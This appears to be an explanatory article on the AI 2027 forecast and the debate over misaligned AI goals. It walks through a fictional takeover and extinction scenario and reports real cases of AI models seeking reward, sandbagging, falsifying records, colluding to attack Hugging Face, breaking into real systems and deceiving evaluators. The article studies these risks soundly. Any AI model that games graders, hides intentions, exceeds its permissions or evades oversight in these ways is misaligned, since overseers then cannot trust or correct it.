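The later gaps are much larger. The three estimates in the last column add up to 118 years of human work, which the scenario fits into nine months. The authors were very unsure of these numbers, and their 80 percent range for the last gap ran from 2.4 years to a million years. If a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, but they still gave at least a 10 percent chance that it would not come until after 2100, assuming that nobody used more computing power for training. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch expected a slower takeoff, with the first two gaps taking about a year and a half in total, compared with about seven months in the authors' forecast.

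### The limit on computing power

The need for experiments is the main thing that could hold all this back. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and they have a limited number of chips to train them on, so even an AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person has to wait for results.

Kokotajlo and Lifland did allow for this. They assumed that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster, but gave them a multiplier of only 5, because the company would still have to run the experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Most of the gain comes from using chips better. A team that can code its next experiment almost immediately can make good use of all the company's chips for a while. AIs can also check experiments for bugs beforehand and stop them early if they aren't working.

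Their calculation for the superhuman AI researcher shows the size of the effect more clearly. They first imagined everyone at the company working 30 times as fast, which would leave each person with a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work. They guessed that this would cut progress per hour of work to 22 percent of normal, so the shortage of chips would reduce the speedup from 30 times to about 7 (30 × 0.22). They multiplied this by 3 because there would also be 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 because all of them would be as good as the company's best researcher. Finally, they roughly halved the result because copies of one model share the same blind spots, which gave a total speedup of about 26 times.

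The evidence for these numbers is thin. The 22 percent comes largely from an informal poll in which six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. Their median answer was 60 percent of normal speed. The authors lowered this to 40 percent because researchers at the leading companies probably depend more on computing power, then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the computing power. A separate survey of five current or former employees of leading companies led to a multiplier of 24, close to the forecast's 25. But when the authors estimated the effect of each advantage of automated researchers and multiplied the estimates, they got 417, which they set aside because it "feels too high". They had used much the same method for the superhuman coder, where the answer seemed reasonable. The authors disclosed all this, and the multiplier of 25 is best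 read as an informed guess.

To get beyond a multiplier of 25, the AIs in the scenario need what the authors call research taste, the ability to pick better experiments and learn more from each one. The median estimate from eight current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind was that a company would progress about six times as fast if all its staff were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one. Taste accounted for a factor of about 3.25 in that speedup. The authors placed the superintelligent AI researcher above the best human by twice the gap between the best and typical researchers. Since 3.25 × 3.25 is about 10, the multiplier goes from 25 to 250. Nobody has observed research taste above the human range, so this calculation assumes that the pattern seen in people continues beyond it.

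Other researchers think the shortage of chips matters more. The dispute is about how many times the value of AIs' research work doubles each time the total amount of research done so far doubles. Each improvement comes faster than the last if that number is above one, and progress slows down if it is below one. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that it would be about four. Tom Davidson, whose approach to diminishing returns they borrowed, had estimated two in 2022 and later 1.2. Erdil and Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, argued that it is probably near or below one after allowing for experiments and data. The number also falls as AI approaches whatever limits exist, so a loop that starts at 1.2 might not run for long.

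In the scenario, people have a few weeks to notice that the AI is misaligned and do something about it. A slower takeoff would give them longer, though a misaligned AI would be just as dangerous in the end.

### The vote and the race ending

In September 2027 OpenBrain's safety researchers find evidence, but not proof, that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add noise to its internal workings, it gets better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that it had been holding back on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to *The New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee the company. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China's best AI project is only two months behind.

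In the race ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to carry on. The company makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 is in charge of designing its successor, Agent-5, and makes it loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. Agent-5 is extremely good at office politics. By the end of 2027 it is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals, many of whom talk to it for hours every day.

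In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI tells its government the same about America. Both countries let their AIs design weapons and run factories, which are making a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two sides make peace and agree to replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about both countries. The two AIs design it together and give it their own goals.

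In AI 2027, there are cures for most diseases, poverty has ended, and people who no longer have real jobs receive a generous income. Then the robot economy runs out of space. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way. It infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the survivors.

Kokotajlo later gave a shorter version of this argument on *The Daily Show*, with the same turning point, when the AIs can run factories and power stations without human help. In the scenario, the AI is useful and charming until it no longer needs people, and most people think the alignment problem has been solved. It never escapes from its data center or fights a war against humanity.

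Lifland told Filan that he and his co-authors thought the outcome was "overdetermined" once everyone was deferring to misaligned AIs, and that the biological weapon was just one way it might happen. But predicting that AIs would take over is different from predicting that they would kill people. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that it was "quite plausible" that an AI like Agent-4 would care about people's well-being to some extent. Such an AI might take over and leave people alive but powerless, which is probably the sort of future Kokotajlo meant by "something similarly bad".

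### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, two committee members change sides and the vote is 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work. The copies can't agree on a story, and the researchers catch them lying. Agent-4 had worked out how to understand the inner workings of an AI's mind and had hidden this from the company, planning to use the knowledge to control its successor. OpenBrain shuts it down.

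The company then goes back to an older design that reasons in plain English, so that people can read its thoughts. The first version, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it can't plot without somebody noticing. It is also a weaker researcher, with a progress multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70. To keep America ahead, the president merges the leading companies' projects and gives OpenBrain most of their chips, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. Researchers try one training method after another, read the resulting models' thoughts to see what went wrong, and eventually produce an aligned model, Safer-2. It helps build Safer-3, which helps build Safer-4, a superintelligence, in April 2028.

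China's AI is also superintelligent by then, but misaligned. It secretly offers to betray its government, and Safer-4 agrees to give it some of the resources of outer space in return. There is no war. Robots and new medicines make nearly everyone better off, a bloodless coup brings democracy to China in 2030, and people start to settle the solar system.

However, the AIs take their orders from the oversight committee, which by this point consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The committee mostly leaves the 2028 election alone, but nobody could stop it from interfering. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the committee might hand power back, perhaps because its members disagree and some of them go to Congress. They thought it might also keep power, and with superintelligent help it could probably do so indefinitely. So even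 the hopeful ending could turn into the permanent dictatorship that Kokotajlo warned about in July 2026.

AI 2027 does not propose the slowdown ending as a plan, and its authors thought that ending made optimistic assumptions about how hard alignment is. Lifland told Filan that they had tried for some time to write a good ending in which solving alignment takes longer than two or three months, but couldn't find one where the politics seemed realistic. He said they all agreed that the people in the slowdown ending could not have been very confident that things would turn out well. On this view, a good outcome depends either on alignment being fairly easy or on governments behaving in ways the authors found hard to imagine.

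### Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2025

AI 2027 gives no probability for either ending. Its authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and later added the slowdown ending to show what success might look like. The close votes therefore don't mean that the two endings are equally likely.

Kokotajlo discussed the scenario with Patel in a podcast episode also called *AI 2027*. Secondhand accounts of the interview give his estimate of the chance of catastrophe at the time as 70 to 80 percent. He had been using the 70 percent figure since 2023, and the 80 percent figure is too little evidence to conclude that writing the scenario had made him more pessimistic. The scenario gives no such estimate for any of his co-authors. Lifland said the team had different views about how likely things were to go well after a slowdown, so the 70 percent figure is Kokotajlo's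 estimate rather than the team's.

Kokotajlo's 70 percent estimate covers every route to catastrophe, including the many that nobody has written down, so no one could get it by multiplying the probabilities of the events in this one scenario. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, all ten have only an 11 percent chance of happening.

Still, for any AI takeover to happen, somebody has to build an AI powerful enough to take over, it has to have the wrong goals, and people have to fail to stop it. For there to be a 70 percent chance of all three, each needs about an 89 percent chance on average, given the ones before it (0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.70). *AI 2027* has a detailed but uncertain model of how soon the first could happen. For the second, the authors relied mostly on their understanding of how companies train AI.

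## Why superintelligence might have the wrong goals

A company can write down the goals it wants an AI to have and train the AI on that document, but, as Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in the scenario, the company "can't check to see whether or not it worked".

Kokotajlo has made the rest of the argument in pieces, in the scenario's supplements and in interviews. Put in order, it has five premises:

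1. Training rewards an AI for what it does. It doesn't install the goals that the developers chose.
2. Several different goals can lead to the same good behavior in training, so good behavior doesn't reveal which of them the AI has.
3. A capable AI with some other goal may behave well anyway, because bad behavior would lead its developers to retrain it or shut it down.
4. Companies in a race will put such an AI to work anyway, and rely on it more as it improves.
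5. Once AIs no longer need people, human survival depends on what the AIs value.

An AI could have the wrong goals without hating people or feeling anything. A "goal" here means whatever best explains what the AI does across many situations.

### Six kinds of goal

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) illustrates the gap between rewards and goals with an experiment on a tiny neural network. Researchers trained it to find a piece of cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese near the top right. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network walked past it to the top-right corner. In training, "get the cheese" and "go to the corner, then get the cheese" had earned the same rewards, so the rewards didn't distinguish between them. The network learned whichever goal was easier for it to learn. Kokotajlo calls predicting which goal that will be "more an art than a science".

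A network that small doesn't understand what people want from it, but a modern language model usually does. Kokotajlo accepts this, and his forecast assumes an AI that understands human intentions as well as a person would. But an AI could understand an intention without adopting it, just as people often know exactly what their parents, teachers and bosses want and do something else.

The forecast is about Agent-3, the scenario's AI model that codes better than any human. Kokotajlo sorted its possible goals into six groups. He, Larsen and Lifland then separately guessed how likely each group was to "feature prominently" in a true account of the AI's behavior.

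| Goal | What the AI would pursue | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written goals | What the company's document tells it to | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Intended goals | What the developers meant, even where the document differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of these | Some of those goals but not others, or a convenient reading of them | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | A high score from the training process | 50% | 5% | 20% |
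| Proxies | Things that went along with high scores in training, such as knowledge, resources or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | For instance, ideas from science fiction in its training text, or conclusions from its own moral reasoning | 50% | 90% | 50% |

An AI could have several of these goals at once, so each column adds up to more than 100 percent. All three forecasters also thought it at least 80 percent likely that the AI would follow one goal in some circumstances and a different one in others. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that won't blatantly violate its lofty mission but otherwise pursues profit.

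The table allows a rough check on his 70 percent. He gave the written goals a 25 percent chance of featuring prominently and the intended goals 15 percent. The chance that at least one does is therefore at most 40 percent, which leaves at least 60 percent for neither. The same calculation gives minimums of 65 percent for Larsen and only 20 percent for Lifland. The three wrote a scenario together, and they called themselves extremely uncertain.

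However, the 60 percent isn't a chance of catastrophe, because it includes distorted goals that most people could live with, such as a version of "always be honest" that allows white lies. The forecast also doesn't cover superintelligence directly, since Agent-3 is only the first step toward it.

Kokotajlo also described how an AI could start out well and go wrong later in training. A model first learns to predict text, which lets it imitate almost any character. Its developers then train it to play a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and he expected this to work more or less as intended. In his account, the problem arises in the next stage, when they train it on long, difficult tasks and mostly reward it for finishing them.

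The AI's character can then change in two ways. Its ideas can loosen, so that it comes to count a convenient turn of phrase as "honest". It can also acquire new drives. For example, an AI might keep gathering information and resources because they help it to be helpful. Working out that justification every time takes effort, so training gradually removes it, and the AI ends up seeking resources whether or not they make it useful to anyone. Later the AI's goals stabilize, and it learns to give its trainers whatever they are looking for. When copies of it are running AI research, they might scheme against the company. Kokotajlo thought this would depend on how strongly the original character valued honesty and how much of that survived the later training.

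In the scenario, Agent-3 ends up with a badly distorted version of its written goals, and Agent-4 ends up with drives for things like knowledge and power. That particular guess could be wrong without undermining the argument, but most of the likely alternatives would have to be dangerous in a superintelligence, which is harder to establish.

### Do models learn to chase the score?

Kokotajlo and Larsen differed most over whether AIs would come to pursue reward. The argument that they would is that an AI with any other goal will sometimes score lower than it could, and training will keep correcting it until its goal is a high score. Kokotajlo himself listed several objections, including that most people aren't obsessed with their own brain's rewards and that a careful company could set traps by offering an AI a high score for something plainly forbidden.

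Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research found a way to test this, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They faced the same problem as in the maze example. A model that tries to please its grader (the automated process that scores its work) acts just like one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

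So the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the developers preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. In each case, a model that serves its developers should use the style they prefer, while a model that seeks reward should use the grader's. To check the method, the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party each time.

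They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one long training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The model's choices changed much less over the run when the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leaders. The training seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

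In the most striking test, which involved honesty, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

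The late version looks very honest judged only by the 9 percent. An evaluator who tested it where honesty was rewarded would have been reassured.

These were coding tasks, the trend varied between them, and OpenAI doesn't release models without safety training. The results are stronger evidence against Larsen's 5 percent than for Kokotajlo's 50. They also don't distinguish a model that pursues a high score for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other goal, such as by avoiding retraining. Only the second would be the schemer in Kokotajlo's story. If models only pursue high scores, companies can get better behavior by improving the grading, at least while the grader can still tell good work from bad.

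The paper also collects examples from other models. In a single test, one version of Claude, Anthropic's AI, obtained the answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution to appear honest, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In another Claude model, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was paying attention to the grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. In some of these, neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading, so anyone relying on that reasoning would have missed them.

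A model that learns to cheat by exploiting a narrow fault in grading may also start to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks and the model learned to cheat at them. It then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Højmark and colleagues found that an open OpenAI model's average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training in cheating. There are partial remedies for these effects.

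### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposedly cut off from the others. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat, found one another and cooperated on a shared message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models.

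Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and written. They concluded that the agents' main goal was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could get passing scores on tasks they couldn't do. Agents joined the attack although they recognized it was outside their assignment. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Others worked on falsifying records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

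Much of this effort was unnecessary. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

The incident is strong evidence of score-seeking, which went as far as organized deception and a break-in at an outside company. It is much weaker evidence of a lasting hostile goal, since a passing score stops mattering when the test is over. Not every agent took part. On the LessWrong page for the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a reader quoted one that had refused and called the activity malicious. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, though many may not have found it.

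One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. This is probably right, but it isn't very reassuring, because in Kokotajlo's account an AI also deceives people and gains power as a means to some other goal, which could be quite mundane.

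METR acknowledged limits to its investigation. The investigators had too much text to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published version, although METR said that any omission important to its conclusions was disclosed. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training.

### Claude on real websites

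In four tests of hacking skill, Anthropic's Claude models gained access to real companies' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the behavior to two recurring faults. Claude's reasoning was biased, in that it tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the internet was real, and Claude was reckless, in that it was willing to do harm to finish a task.

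The following month the company disclosed some milder cases, this time from everyday internal use as well as from tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- running commands on a server by way of a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required payment or permission
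- getting around the limits on its own tool for reading web pages

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in one case Claude sent the police a tip it had invented. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

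These cases fit carelessness much better than a long-term plan. An AI with such a plan would be unlikely to draw attention to itself by sending the police a false tip. But Anthropic didn't want Claude to ignore restrictions and had trained it not to cause harm, so the cases support the claim that training doesn't reliably give an AI the goals its developers choose.

There is less evidence that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes staged scenarios in which models did things like leak secrets to a competitor, often against direct orders. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to decide first whether it was in a test, and it misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. At the time, Anthropic had seen no such behavior in real deployments. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's alignment blog had case studies of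 models that protected another model, tried to shape an evaluation, or steered a human coworker, all against a user's instructions. These cases are closer to what Kokotajlo fears than a false police tip is, because the models were pursuing something the user hadn't asked for, but they are still far from a plan that lasts for years.

In response to the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some releases, gave some models to selected partners first, and paused some training, "but neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). So competition still left room for some caution, contrary to a crude version of Kokotajlo's argument. Nobody knows what a company would do with evidence that its most valuable model was working against it, particularly if a rival were two months behind. *AI 2027* describes that choice,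 in which caution would require a much larger sacrifice than a short pause.

### The case for expecting AIs to behave

Today's models mostly do what people ask, which should count as some evidence against this worry. After finding the four break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It looked for only one kind of misconduct, and the reviewer was the model under suspicion, so it can't show that Claude has good goals. But if training usually produced AIs that would do serious harm whenever they got a chance, the search would probably have found more incidents.

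Kokotajlo discussed this with Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that they agreed on a lot. One important disagreement was over how well future AIs will treat people once the AIs greatly outnumber and outthink them, and how much it matters that current AIs "by and large, seem to be pretty nice".

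Erdil objected mainly to the speed of Kokotajlo's story. He doubts that AIs with fixed computing power and data could keep improving themselves long enough to make many years of progress in a few months. A slower rise would give people more generations of AI to study, and more chances to find faults before an AI is strong enough to exploit them. Kokotajlo replied that once AIs have automated research, progress will probably accelerate a lot and many of current systems' weaknesses will disappear relatively quickly. In that case, the resulting AIs could be very different from the ones people now find pleasant, and developers would have had little time to study them.

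The better a badly motivated AI could fake good behavior, the less reassuring that behavior should be. Suppose a tester initially thinks that a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass a set of tests 99 percent of the time. If a misaligned model would pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 50 to about 34 percent. If a misaligned model is clever enough to pass 98 percent of the time, the chance stays at almost 50 percent. Current models fairly often fail to hide bad motives, so their good behavior is real evidence about them, but the same behavior from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

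Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, thinks Kokotajlo's side sets too high a bar for safe AI motivations. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) argues that AIs with quite alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. On his view, an AI would need to be safe enough in the situations it actually meets to help people make the next generation safer, but it wouldn't need ideal values for every possible situation.

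The weak point is that superintelligence would give an AI options that no earlier model had. To address this, Carlsmith proposes limiting AIs' options as well as shaping their motivations, and using the AIs' work to prepare for each step.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks that fixing cheats and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. According to the summary in Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He too hopes that AIs will find the solution, during the intelligence explosion. Several approaches together could have better odds. If three approaches each had a 30 percent chance and failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be about 66 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). They probably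 wouldn't fail independently, though, since an AI that deceives its developers could defeat several methods at once.

The help also has to come from AIs that people don't yet know they can trust. People can fairly safely accept work they can check, such as a mathematical proof, even from a model that pursues only a high score. Alignment research is harder to check, and such a model would aim for results that look convincing.

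Still, companies have strong reasons to fix a model that fakes its work. Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed whether misalignment would itself slow down AI's improvement of AI. It might, because an AI that cheats on experiments does bad research however fast it works, and a company might have to fix much of this score-seeking before it could automate its research at all. But this commercial pressure wouldn't do much about an AI that worked honestly and well for now because it had plans for later.

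Efforts to fix known faults have had encouraging but incomplete results. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its old blackmail tests. When it put newer Claude models through replicas of the break-in scenarios, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82 percent to between 31 and 33 percent, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that watches for models trying to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. These measures work on faults that people can see, but an AI that did nothing wrong until it was sure of winning would give them nothing to fix. There is no direct evidence so far that such an AI exists.

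### Would a misaligned AI kill everyone?

Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control, with misaligned AIs "running the show", unless AI companies slow down substantially. When Patel introduced him to listeners as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years, Kokotajlo corrected him, saying, "I don't think that we will probably all be dead in a couple years."

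This fits "all humans dead or something similarly bad" much better than "extinction", the answer newspapers reported from *The Daily Show*. It leaves open whether he expects people to die later.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more definite. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, he said yes, if people build it with anything like modern methods and their current understanding.

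An AI could kill people without wanting them dead. It might need their land and energy for factories, as in the ending of *AI 2027* where the robot economy runs out of space. It might see them as a threat, since people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival or try to switch the first one off. Or it might not care what its industry did to the air and water.

There are also reasons to expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals to spare humanity. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so an AI that could build throughout the solar system would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. Training on human text, with at least some reward for kindness, could also leave the AI with some concern for people even if most of its goals had gone wrong, and a little concern might be enough when it had so little to lose by sparing them.

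But an AI would give up little by sparing people only once it could easily build elsewhere. In the early years its factories would be on Earth, where people might interfere with them. Even an AI with some concern for people might not give them a life they would want. If it had a distorted idea of human welfare, it might keep them safe and comfortable but never let them decide anything again.

The six kinds of goal would therefore have different consequences for people. An AI that mainly wants resources has the clearest reason to displace them. Højmark and colleagues mention that an AI that wants a high score might try to seize control of the scoring. It would then have to guard against anyone who could take control back. The distorted version of human goals, which Kokotajlo thought most likely for Agent-3, also gives people the best chance of surviving, so his forecast supports a high chance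 of takeover better than a high chance of extinction.

### If the AIs do obey

Kokotajlo has also warned of a danger that would remain even if researchers solved alignment. He told 80,000 Hours that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". If one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, he said, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Nobody currently knows how to choose the values those minds have. If researchers worked that out, somebody would get to choose the values behind almost every decision.

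Dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can stall and workers can strike. AIs that did all those jobs and obeyed orders would remove these limits, and a ruler who controlled them might never face a serious challenge. Better alignment makes this danger worse unless there are also rules about who gives the orders.

It isn't clear whether the 70 percent includes such a future. A permanent dictatorship would surely count as "something similarly bad", and Kokotajlo himself mentioned dictators when listing the dangers in July. But when he explained the remaining 30 percent in 2023, he attributed about a third of it to a technical breakthrough, most likely a way to make AIs honest. He would hardly have counted that breakthrough so fully as a reason for hope if he had expected obedient AIs to lead to tyranny. His statement to Patel was also about misaligned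 AIs, as were nearly all his reported remarks on *The Daily Show*.

The number therefore probably refers mainly to AIs with the wrong goals. If it leaves out dictatorship, his estimate of the chance of a terrible future is higher than 70 percent. For example, if a quarter of the remaining 30 percent involved a few people taking permanent control, the total would be 77.5 percent. If the 70 percent includes, say, 10 points for dictatorship, his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is 60 percent.

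## 2025 to February 2026: criticism and later dates

In the year after *AI 2027* came out, its dates drew more detailed criticism than its claims about AIs' goals. The dates came partly from a model whose code anyone could download, so critics could check the calculations.

### How the model extended METR's trend

METR measures an AI's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and giving the same tasks to the AI. AIs tend to succeed at tasks that take people minutes and fail at those that take people days. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, or 80 percent of the time under a stricter standard. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* adds that people can usually do better on a hard task by spending longer on it, but an AI's score levels off once the task is outside its horizon.

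Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) started the original model in *Timelines Forecast* with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. They assumed that the horizon would double in the next 4.5 months, a compromise between the trend since 2019 and the faster one since 2024. After that, Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that the doubling time would stay the same, a 45 percent chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before, and a 10 percent chance that the doublings would slow down.

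If the doublings get shorter, the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. The total time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

The table compares the two kinds of growth, counting 2,000 hours as a year of work.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months needed if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hour | 9 | 8.6 |
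| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours (about six weeks of work) | 45 | 29.3 |
| 16 | About 8 years of work | 72 | 36.7 |
| 20 | About 130 years of work | 90 | 39.5 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 45 |

The two columns hardly differ at first, so early data is weak evidence for which is right. Jurkovic thought an AI would need a horizon of about a month and a half to become a superhuman coder, the milestone that the scenario places in March 2027. Lifland thought it would need a horizon of ten years. AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold in December 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2031 if the doubling time stays constant, or in August 2027 and spring 2028 if it shrinks.

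The full model then added a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and moved the dates earlier to account for AI helping with the research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027. A second method, which estimated the time needed to close each remaining gap between a research benchmark and real work, gave 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After allowing for factors the models left out, Lifland settled on 2030, Jurkovic on 2028, and three professional forecasters from FutureSearch on 2033.

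### The critique by titotal

The most thorough criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal reviewed the roughly 300 lines of code and criticized both the model's structure and its numbers.

Criticism focused on the last row of the table. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user had started the simulation with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still gave a median date of 2035 for a superhuman coder, with a peak in mid-2026.

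The date does depend heavily on the 10 percent figure. If each doubling were 5 percent shorter than the last, the curve would reach infinity in September 2032. At 15 percent, it would do so in September 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic had not explained why they chose 10 percent, and the simulation varied most of its inputs to reflect uncertainty but kept this one fixed.

The model also fitted the past poorly. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI research was going about 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI tools was 3 to 30 percent. The code applied the model's growing speedup to every case, so even the supposedly exponential case grew faster than exponentially. That case matched METR's earlier measurements only loosely, and the version in which each doubling took less time than the last matched them even less well.

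Other problems were with presentation. In the write-up, the second method fitted a curve to benchmark scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. At first titotal called this a falsehood, then apologized after finding those dates in a table. A widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" didn't come from the model.

To show that the data could support very different forecasts, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A final graph showed the second curve with five others, each with a plausible rationale, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of the curves and objected most to people making life decisions based on such a model.

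### What the forecasters conceded

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They first commented that the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, then edited the comment to say that it might. The AI Futures Project published their full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, about six months later.

The most important mistake was in how the code estimated AI's effect on the speed of research on the way to a superhuman coder. Lifland put that speed at 1.1 times normal at the start and 8.5 times at the end. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the extra speed, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. Fixing this moved the median nine months later. It also made the model fit the past better when each doubling takes less time than the last, an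 improvement that AI Futures Project attributed largely to luck.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, found more problems. With Lifland's inputs, all the corrections together moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent. That is a large change for a forecast whose selling point was a date about two years away, though 30 percent is still a serious possibility.

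The forecasters also apologized for the graph, which had its own bug, but they defended faster-than-exponential growth and said they should have given it more than a 45 percent chance. They reasoned that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if anyone builds one, the trend must eventually grow faster than any exponential. They also argued that long projects mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has learned to manage a one-year project may need little more to manage a two-year one.

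The first argument shows that the curve must bend before such an AI arrives, but it doesn't establish when the bend starts, and the arrival date depends on that. Lifland guessed that the bend would become substantial only at tasks of weeks to months, which would mean the original curve was too steep for shorter tasks.

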